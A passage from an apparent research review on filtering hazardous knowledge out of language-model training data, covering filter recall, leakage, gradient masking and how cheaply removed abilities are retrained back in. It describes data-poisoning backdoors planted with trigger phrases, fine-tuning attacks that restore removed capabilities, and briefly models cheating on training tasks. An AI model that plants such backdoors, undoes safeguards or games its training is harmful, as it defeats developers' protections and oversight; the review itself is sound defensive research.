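A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less, because loss falls slowly as computation C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α) for some small α. A modest difference in loss therefore corresponds to a large difference in computation. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher. Token filtering would still be clearly better, but the difference in loss would be much smaller than the difference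 between slowdowns of 7,000 and 30.

The 7,000 figure is also less certain than the 30. Rathi and Radford say their models span a factor of about a hundred in computation, so to reach 7,000 they must have extended the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained.

Token filtering may also do better on loss because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, models from both methods scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of these exams and on the medical subjects in MMLU, so token filtering had removed somewhat more medical knowledge.

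The difference was clearer when the models had to write their own answers to health questions that people commonly search for. Claude judged the answers, and token filtering made them 10 to 20 times less correct, while document filtering had a smaller effect. One token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. The document-filtered model correctly connected botulism with food but named the wrong bacteria. A multiple-choice exam on which both models score near chance would not show this difference.

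Token filtering might help less with hazardous knowledge than with medicine. Medical remarks appear in all kinds of writing, while detailed knowledge about weapons is probably concentrated in fewer documents, which a document filter could delete whole. But if important details appear in passing in long papers about something else, token filtering could remove them and leave the rest of each paper. Rathi and Radford did not test either possibility.

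### How much useful knowledge is lost

None of the three teams found a large loss of general ability. In the O'Brien experiment, the average score on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and hardly changed with the weak one.

These averages can't rule out a small loss. With the weak filter, the score on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, rose by seven points. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have improved the model's predictions that much. If a score can move by seven points for unrelated reasons, a real loss of one or two points would be easy to miss. In the final phase, the team also filled the gaps left by the weak filter with scientific documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, which gave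 this filter an advantage over simple deletion.

Any loss of legitimate knowledge would be greatest in subjects close to the filtered material, where the measurements are weaker. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because both overlap with WMDP. That made sense for measuring the effect on the rest of biology, but it means that nobody measured any loss of the virology that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

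The O'Brien team read a sample of the documents their filters had removed. Many were biomedical papers, as intended, but others were non-technical articles on the economic and social effects of COVID-19, and one was about monitoring droughts. Most of what the filters flagged on the question-and-answer site StackExchange was probably harmless. None of the general tests would detect a loss of knowledge about the economics of a pandemic.

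Chen and colleagues found that their more aggressive filtering thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in those subjects or in general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results varied a lot between thresholds.

Rathi and Radford measured this side effect in the most detail. They trained models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. In the largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other subjects.

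Rathi and Radford also found that document filtering can make a model harder to control. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They suspect that the token-filtered models learned to separate words they had trained on from words they hadn't. Such a model could refuse a whole subject but would have difficulty treating its branches differently, for example by answering questions on neurology and refusing those on infectious disease.

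According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This holds for the tests that researchers have run, but developers also have to consider related tasks. In some fields, there may be no clear boundary between hazardous and useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of computer security, where defending a network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

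One alternative is to keep the knowledge and label it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence during further training, so that the model learns to treat those passages differently. It reports that this suppressed answers on the hazardous test and kept 93% of the original model's MMLU score, a better balance than the unlearning and refusal methods used for comparison. But the model still learns the hazardous material, and Chen and colleagues rejected a similar approach because a jailbreak might bring that knowledge out.

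### What developers disclose

A current model report may contain little about filtering, as the one for Reflection AI's Beam shows. Beam, released in November 2026, has 501 billion weights and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many tokens as the O'Brien models. Reflection has released the weights, which makes filtering especially important. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers filtering in one paragraph, mostly on personal data and sexual content. The paragraph doesn't mention weapons or give figures for how much text the filters removed or how accurate they were.

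The same report is much more precise about refusal training. It states that safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in one stage, and that another stage used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection also tested the finished model's abilities in biology and chemistry and put it in the lowest risk category it describes, meaning that the model adds little to what comparable public models already offer. This test can't show what the filtering contributed, because there is no unfiltered version of Beam to compare it with.

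Beam isn't unusual in this respect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model reports often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computation this took. It also suggests that results may depend on details of how a developer builds the filter, which outsiders can't see.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the preferred safeguard for them. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Such targets are easier to define than targets in text because a sequence database normally records which organism each entry came from. But here too, outsiders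 can't tell how much the filter achieved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that we don't know how Evo 2 would have performed without it.

It would also be useful for developers to disclose when filtering began. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering was about ten times less effective if it started 40% of the way through training. A developer who filters only the final, high-quality part of the corpus may therefore get much less protection than one who filters from the start.

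Developers have their own reason to measure these things early, because otherwise they may not discover that a filter doesn't work until the end of a long training run. They could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and publish the difference between them along with the share of text removed. The O'Brien team trained several such models for less than half a million dollars. A small pair wouldn't show exactly how well the filter would work in a much larger model, but outsiders would learn far more from it than from a sentence saying that filtering took place.

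## How much does a model learn from the documents a filter misses?

The few percent of target documents that a filter misses can teach a model a fact completely or not at all, depending mainly on how many of them state it. Small models learn invented facts quickly over the first 300 or so exposures. In experiments with deliberately wrong labels, even small error rates made filters much less effective. Filtering has so far worked better on larger models, up to 5 billion weights, but this trend could reverse in much larger ones.

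### How often a model must see a fact

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, but many documents may state the same fact, and a model can learn that fact from the ones the filter misses. Suppose a filter with 98% recall misses documents at random. A fact stated in 50,000 documents would remain in about 1,000, while a fact stated in 500 would remain in about ten. The model would probably learn the first fact but not the second.

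*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. The researchers added invented facts to the training text of models with 360 million weights, varied how often each fact appeared, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on synthetic text, models memorised facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

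Studies of natural text suggest that models learn facts more slowly, but these studies may overcount exposures. They count how often the corpus mentions a person or thing, and many mentions leave out the fact in question.

No fixed number of exposures separates the facts a model learns from those it doesn't, partly because models also forget. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures how recall changes with the number of times a model has been exposed to a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to answer correctly about facts that appeared more often in the training data. This pattern held across languages and appeared early in training.

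How much a model learns from a document also depends on when it sees the document. The billion-weight model in *LMEnt* learned facts best in the last stretch of training, even though the algorithm adjusts the weights least at that stage. One possible reason is that the model had little time left to forget them. If so, a document that the filter misses near the end of the corpus could do more harm than one it misses near the beginning.

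Because models forget, a fact may also have to appear at some minimum frequency for a model to learn it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) proposes a *learnability threshold*, an interval between appearances beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Deleting most copies of a fact lengthens the intervals, so a filter could keep a model from learning it without finding every copy.

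*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related sharp threshold. The researchers mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, a model with 410 million weights learned almost none of them. At 40%, it got about 80% of the facts right. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million weights still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

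Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by storing patterns that help it predict web text in general, and it stores biographies only if they are common enough that doing so reduces the loss more. Larger models have more capacity, so their threshold is lower.

Some missed documents also teach much more than others. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training text, describes a test on the strongly filtered O'Brien model. The researchers trained the model further, mostly on proxy biology, and estimated how much each token improved its answers to the robust WMDP questions. When they repeated this training without the most influential tenth of the tokens, loss on the questions rose 21 times as much as when they left out a random tenth. A filter with high recall could therefore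 still miss much of the most influential text.

### What planted documents show

Research on poisoning attacks gives another estimate of how little text a model needs to learn something. In these attacks, someone plants documents in the corpus to give the model a hidden behaviour. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) measured the planted documents as a share of the corpus and found that 0.001% was enough for one kind of attack. If success depends on that share, an attacker has to plant more documents as corpora grow.

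In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text of 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though those documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100, the attack failed. Its success therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text.

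If models learned facts in the same way, a larger model would need a filter with higher recall, because developers usually train larger models on more text. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per weight, a model with 13 billion weights gets about 22 times as much text as one with 600 million. If target documents were equally common in both corpora and the filter had the same recall, it would miss about 22 times as many in the larger one. To keep that number the same, the developer would have to reduce the share missed from, say, 2% to 0.09%. *Beyond Data Filtering* uses the poisoning results to argue that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers.

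However, a planted trigger is easier to learn than most hazardous knowledge. The attacker writes every poisoned document to teach the same simple association, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. To help someone with a hazardous task, a model needs many facts, which different authors state in different words among other material. Planted behaviour can also fade. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the switch became less reliable when they continued training on clean text.

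Hazardous facts may in one respect be easier for a model to learn than arbitrary triggers, because a filtered corpus still contains a lot of ordinary science that could help the model make sense of them, while nothing in the corpus helps it learn a trigger.

The poisoning results seem to conflict with those of Gu and colleagues, who found that the share of the text did matter. Capacity could explain the difference, because a single trigger takes up almost no room in a model, while hundreds of thousands of biographies can fill a small one. Gu's models also needed a roughly constant number of exposures when biographies were common, and that number rose sharply only when biographies became rarer. Hazardous knowledge probably takes up little of a large model's capacity, so the number of missed documents is likely to be a better guide to how much the model learns than their share of the corpus.

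### What happens when labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors directly. Their best token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford then flipped a random share *r* of its labels, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, which gives:

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

The researchers raised the error rate by flipping some of the labels. Flipping 5% of them, for example, raised it from 11% to about 15%. They trained models with up to 521 million weights at each level of error. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases made less and less difference.

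A developer with a poor classifier could compensate with a much lower threshold, which would also remove more harmless text. Rathi and Radford expected larger models to cope with this loss because they could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. The results partly supported this, since heavier filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping general knowledge as models grew. But at any given size, heavier filtering made models worse at everything.

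This gives only limited support for using bad classifiers, because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of one with flipped labels. Lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier is unsure about the documents it misses, but it may confidently score some of them as harmless. The approach also relies on larger models learning harmless subjects from less text, but the same ability would help them learn medicine from the documents the filter misses.

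Rathi and Radford also trained large classifiers on labels from a very small one. The large token classifier made fewer errors than the small one that labeled its training data, but the large document classifier did worse than the small one. Developers who filter whole documents, as O'Brien's and Chen's teams did, may therefore depend more on good initial labels than developers who filter tokens.

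In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues tested a simpler case. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They then left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so the filter kept them. Even a few missed stories made the model much better at predicting Spanish.

The team's figures imply that the full corpus contained about 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter that missed 1% would leave about seven million. Nearly all the missed stories use the same common words and grammar, so each one reinforces what the model learned from the others. Missed biology documents would not all repeat the same rare laboratory detail, so a filter for hazardous knowledge would probably fail less quickly than the Spanish test suggests.

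### When the missed documents have something in common

In both experiments, the researchers chose the filter's errors at random, which leaves a few copies of every fact in the training data. A real filter tends to miss similar documents, so it may leave every copy of some facts in place.

For very common facts, random errors are worse than a blind spot, because the copies that remain may be enough to teach the model all of them. For rare facts, a blind spot is worse, because it leaves in every copy of the facts it covers, while random errors might leave too few copies of any rare fact for the model to learn it. Detailed hazardous knowledge is presumably rare, so experiments with random errors may make a filter look safer than it is.

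Random errors are also harsher than real ones because they affect central medical terms as often as borderline words. A real classifier tends to make mistakes on borderline words, which probably teach little medicine.

Models often fail to carry a fact from one language to another, a problem that *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* investigates. If a filter works only in English, a model might learn something hazardous from Portuguese text and be unable to state it in English. A developer who tested the model only in English would miss this knowledge, but a user could get it by asking in Portuguese.

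Shilov and colleagues also ran an experiment with more realistic errors. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. Each article got only one topic, so an article about a disease could count as medicine and stay in the corpus, along with any biology it contained. A filter that deleted only the biology articles left the model with more knowledge of biology than one that also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. However, the broader filter did more damage to the model's knowledge of those neighbouring subjects.

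### Do larger models learn more from what is left?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes, the largest with 5 billion weights. The training data was web pages, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 1% more text on specialist subjects. The filtered models were trained on the virology text but not on the cybersecurity text, the nuclear physics text or the code in Lisp, a rare programming language. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest.

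Roland and colleagues suggest a reason. Small models get better at any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from the text the filter leaves in. Larger models go on to learn things specific to the subject, and for that they need the text the filter removed.

Protein models show the same trend. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. One test measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations on a protein correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing viral proteins from training lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. But most of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost no loss.

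These two studies provide little evidence about missed documents, because their filters were designed to miss hardly any. Roland and colleagues sorted text by its source and treated the labels as accurate, although the web pages they kept probably contained some cybersecurity content. Maiwald and colleagues used database records of which organism each protein came from, and their widest filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms. Rathi and Radford's classifier made ordinary classification errors, so their experiment is better evidence about imperfect filters, but their largest model was smaller.

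Filtering counts as "more effective" here if the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, even if the filtered model still learns more about the target. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation for viruses rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones. The risk from a particular model depends on how much it knows, not on how much more it would have known without the filter.

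Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be "U-shaped", because a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found suggest how. As models grow, they first become large enough to learn the target knowledge from the full corpus, which widens the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. At some larger size, they might also learn it from what the filter missed, and the gap would begin to close. In that case, all the experiments so far could have used models too small to reach the turning point. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models may give little or no indication of how well larger ones learn a narrow subject.

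*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. That result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the filtering was ineffective because of the models' size.

The evidence favours filtering for models of up to about 5 billion weights, but it is too thin to support a forecast for much larger ones. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at each of their two largest sizes, and Reflection AI's Beam is about a hundred times the size of their largest model. A more useful experiment would leave a known number of target documents in the corpus, train models of increasing size on it, and measure how much each one learns about the target.

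### Confining the knowledge instead of deleting it

If some misses are unavoidable, a developer could try to control where in the model the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues call their version of this *selective gradient masking*. A gradient is the set of adjustments that the training algorithm calculates for the weights after each batch of text. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the target and blocks some of the adjustments, depending on how each document is labelled:

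| Text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes what they had stored. In the Spanish experiment, each layer had 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 2,048 other processing units. The reserved part of each layer was one attention head and 64 of the other units.

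The method can also deal with target documents that nobody has labelled. Once the labelled Spanish has trained the reserved weights to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those same weights, an effect researchers call *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, even when no adjustments were blocked.

The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled to see how much would still reach the rest of the model. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas an ordinary filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million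 to 64 million weights.

The method left the model worse at English than one trained on filtered data, and on Wikipedia it slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. But the Wikipedia model lost more biology knowledge than models trained with either filter, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the one trained with the broader filter.

Roland and colleagues tested a similar method on models with 800 million weights, giving each specialist subject its own removable module. With half of the labels missing, the filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The model with modules was only as good as an unfiltered one at 60%. This is a clear improvement, but a model at 60% of its training has still learned a lot about those subjects. Modules also let a developer train one model and switch subjects on only for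 trusted users.

In these experiments, the missing labels were mostly random. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a detector with deliberate blind spots. Removing the reserved part also suppressed behaviour the detector never flagged, but they targeted cheating on training tasks rather than knowledge. It is still unclear whether absorption would work for hazardous text in a language or style that none of the labelled examples share.

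Shilov's models were also far too small for a test such as WMDP, so his team judged them by loss alone. Roland and colleagues did the same, and they don't know how well their modules would work in commercial models or after the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with reversed training steps. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The developer doesn't have to find the missed documents, because the reversed steps work against medical knowledge in general. In a model with about a billion weights, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, and adding the reversed steps raised it by 4.09. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 with filtering alone and 0.59 with both,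 so most of the extra damage was to medicine. However, a high loss alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only become bad at expressing it.

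## Can removed knowledge be put back or worked out?

Removed knowledge is fairly easy to put back. A filtered model can use a missing passage as soon as someone supplies it, and further training has restored removed abilities in protein models for less than $80 of computing time. It is much less certain whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge from the harmless science a filter leaves in, because nobody has tested this on a filtered model that reasons well.

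### Giving the model the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of proxy biology papers. They tested each model once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstracts as well. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, so they could still understand text about the facts that filtering had removed.

In a footnote, the team replies that a model with a search tool would probably add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. Their test is consistent with this, since they designed its questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Supplying a single hazardous passage also differs from linking patient records, where the harm comes from combining two sources, because the passage is already harmful without the model.

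Real tasks seldom depend on a single passage. Someone has to know what to look for, judge which sources are reliable and fit the pieces together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which suggests that models add more than a little to what a search engine provides. They also outscored experts who used the internet on three of the four question sets the experts had answered. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the internet-only group's low scores. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

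This is good evidence against the reply for ordinary models, but it is weaker for filtered models because the study did not separate the effect of the models' stored knowledge from that of their skill at finding and explaining information. Only the skill would remain after filtering. A third group of novices, using a filtered model with web search, would show how much of the advantage remains.

Wen and Li's re-identification experiments give some idea of what search can add. The best models with search identified far more speakers than models working from memory. A patient reader could have found the details the models needed on public web pages, but public information is much easier to exploit when software does the searching.

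A filtered model might search less well for hazardous material, since it may not know which terms to look for or notice when a source is wrong. Rathi and Radford saw a sign of this in their filtered models, which could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. But those models had at most 1.8 billion weights, and a large model with a good grasp of general biology would probably do better. The O'Brien results don't show whether filtering impairs search, because the team never trained its models to act as agents and gave them the right abstract each time.

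Some defences work against supplied text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, stopped the O'Brien models from answering even when given the abstract. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid this protection. No defence the team tried, alone or combined with filtering, worked when they trained the model on proxy biology and also supplied the abstract.

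A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also screen what users send and what the model finds in searches. Screening that catches hazardous text from a search should also catch it from the model's memory, so perfect screening would make the filter unnecessary. Because screening is imperfect, a filter still reduces what a user can get when the screening fails. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in the model's ability to use supplied text, because a developer could give trusted researchers a database of the removed material and keep it from everyone else. These controls don't help once the weights are public, because users can run the model without any screening.

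### Training the knowledge back in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering shows promise for making open-weight models more resistant to harmful tampering. Its main evidence is the O'Brien experiment, in which filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of proxy biology, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Training the filtered models on the same amount of unrelated encyclopedia text did not improve their proxy knowledge. This matters because many users train models on their own documents for legitimate reasons, which can accidentally undo other safeguards.

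Two other studies report much lower figures for filtered models:

| Study | Model size | Subject removed | Test of recovery | Tokens of target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Proxy biology | Questions about the subject | Resistant up to 305 million |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million weights | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
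| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Medicine | Loss on medical journal articles | 0.10 million |

The largest figure is about 3,000 times the smallest, but the three studies measured different things. The 305 million is the length of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, and it counts every document twice because the model trained on the collection twice. Maiwald and colleagues interpret it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. The other two figures are the points at which a filtered model predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did.

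Most of the difference probably comes from the test. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages but tested them on journal articles, whose style even the unfiltered model had probably seen little of. A filtered model can quickly lower its loss on such articles by learning their style, including their standard headings, abbreviations and statistical phrases. It can therefore match the unfiltered model's loss before it has learned as much medicine.

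In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the training data and the test articles both came from Wikipedia, so the filtered models had already learned the style and mainly lacked biology. To catch up, they needed 85 to 92 million tokens of it, roughly two-thirds as much as the filter removed. The full corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The questions in the O'Brien experiment were even more demanding, because a model that has learned a subject's general style and vocabulary may still not have learned a particular fact.

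The breadth of the target also matters. Document filters leave in many scattered medical passages, so the filtered model has less to relearn. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered individual tokens instead, their largest model needed 0.23 million tokens to recover, more than twice as many as with document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing tokens produced almost nine times as much resistance to relearning as removing documents.

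Model size can't explain the order of the results, since the smallest of the three models needed about 900 times as many tokens as the one with a billion weights. Within single studies, the effect of size is inconsistent. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens at 113 million weights and 0.10 million at a billion, even though the larger model had trained on nine times as much text. That is a drop from about 0.006% of pretraining to 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed proportionally less. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens of each removed subject, and the larger filtered models regained less of the lost ability. The team expected this result because a fixed amount is a smaller share of what a larger model would have seen in pretraining.

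The attacks differed in strength too. Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate for their main results and warned that other attacks might work better. For these reasons, the 0.10 million figure doesn't mean that one filter was thousands of times weaker than another. To measure how much protection a filter gives, a developer should use questions about specific facts and try several attacks.

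### What it costs to restore a model

Computing time is cheap in all of these studies. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest O'Brien runs would cost about $50. At similar prices, restoring Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model would cost less than a cent.

The training text may be much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Text about a real hazard could be harder to obtain than text about a harmless proxy. They also say that nobody understands how the effort spent collecting such text affects the result. If a rough collection of public documents works almost as well as a carefully chosen one, this obstacle is small.

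Linkage, such as matching patient records to a voter list, also takes little computing, so its difficulty depends on whether a list with the right details exists and what it costs. But matching a record exposes only one patient. Someone who restores a model can publish the new weights, giving the capability to everyone who downloads them, even if they lack the training text or the skill to restore it themselves. A developer therefore has to consider the most capable person who might try, as well as the typical user.

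### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

A developer could try to make a filtered subject harder to relearn by training the model on false information about it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the results to the final phase of pretraining. This slowed later relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy questions. The team suspects that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

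Glarou and Jaggi had more success with their reversed training steps, which make a model worse at predicting medical documents. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover instead of 0.10 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size:

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
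| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

This trend is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and the computing would cost about four cents at Maiwald's prices. The factor of 20 also depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi continued training their two largest models well past the point of recovery and measured loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The suppressed models still did worse than the document-filtered models. By the end, they did no worse than the token-filtered models, even though the token-filtered models had recovered on journal articles after far less training.

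Suppression also has side effects. In the model with 521 million weights, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made medical knowledge harder to restore than starting at the beginning, but did more damage to knowledge of biology. Labelling errors may also matter more than they do for an ordinary filter, because if a classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, a filter only leaves it out, while suppression may train the model against its contents. Glarou and Jaggi did not test the effect of such errors, and they pretrained each model only once.

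### Biological models trained without viruses

Models of genetic and protein sequences are a useful test because their developers can remove almost every sequence in a chosen group from the training data. Missed sequences therefore have very little effect on the results.

Maiwald and colleagues further trained their filtered protein models on the viral proteins they had left out. Models of every size recovered their average performance on viral proteins. The cost rose with size, from about $1 at 150 million weights to $47–$79 at 3 billion. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, losing less than a tenth of what they regained on viral ones. When later trained on laboratory measurements, the restored model performed almost exactly like one trained on unfiltered data.

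Restoring these models took up to about 1.4 billion tokens, several times more than the longest O'Brien attack. It was still easy, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases and nobody has to write or collect anything. The team concludes that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran similar tests on Evo 2, the genetic model whose developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants. They trained it on some viruses and tested it on others. After less than an hour of training on one specialised chip, it could predict sequences from a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data, as long as it had trained on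 other species in the same genus. Training helped much less when the test species came from a different genus. In one such test the standard measure of prediction error fell by about 20%, and in the other it did not fall significantly.

Maiwald and colleagues saw the same limit when they removed only some groups of viruses from the training data. The models did worse on the missing families but hardly changed on the others. Removing one species therefore achieves little if its close relatives stay in the data, and removing the whole family gives more protection.

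Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge that Evo 2 had without further training. One of their tests, like one of Maiwald's, compared the model's ranking of mutations in viral proteins with laboratory results. Evo 2's own predictions scored only 0.034 out of a possible 1. When the team fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using a small set of laboratory results, the score rose to 0.159, about the same as an unfiltered protein model's.

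The team takes this as evidence that the filtered model already contained the knowledge, which is only partly convincing. On the same test, Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama, an ordinary language model that had not trained on genetic sequences. Llama must therefore have scored about 0.10, so well over half of Evo 2's score didn't require a model of genetics. Some of that score must have come from the laboratory results used for fitting. Wei and colleagues add that even the best scores are modest and that the abilities they found are not readily exploitable.

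A filtered model can also recognise a subject without understanding it. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that viral and cellular proteins still formed separate groups in the internal activity of ESM3-open, which was trained without viral sequences. The model may only be detecting that viral proteins differ from its training data. This signal could be useful for safety, since software that screens for viral sequences might use it.

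### Working it out from permitted science

A model could also recover removed knowledge without new text by combining things it was allowed to learn. Language models can do this in simple cases. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models inferred facts that many training documents implied but none stated. For example, if each of a thousand documents gave the distance from an unnamed city to a different known one, a model might identify the unnamed city. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related results, including models inferring what behaviour their training was meant to produce. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

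However, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models struggled to combine facts they had learned separately, but combined them easily when the facts were in the prompt. This limit probably matters less for models that reason in writing before they answer. They can recall one permitted fact, write it down, do the same with another, and then combine the two as if both had been in the prompt. The tests in *Connecting the Dots* did not allow written reasoning, so they may understate what current models can do.

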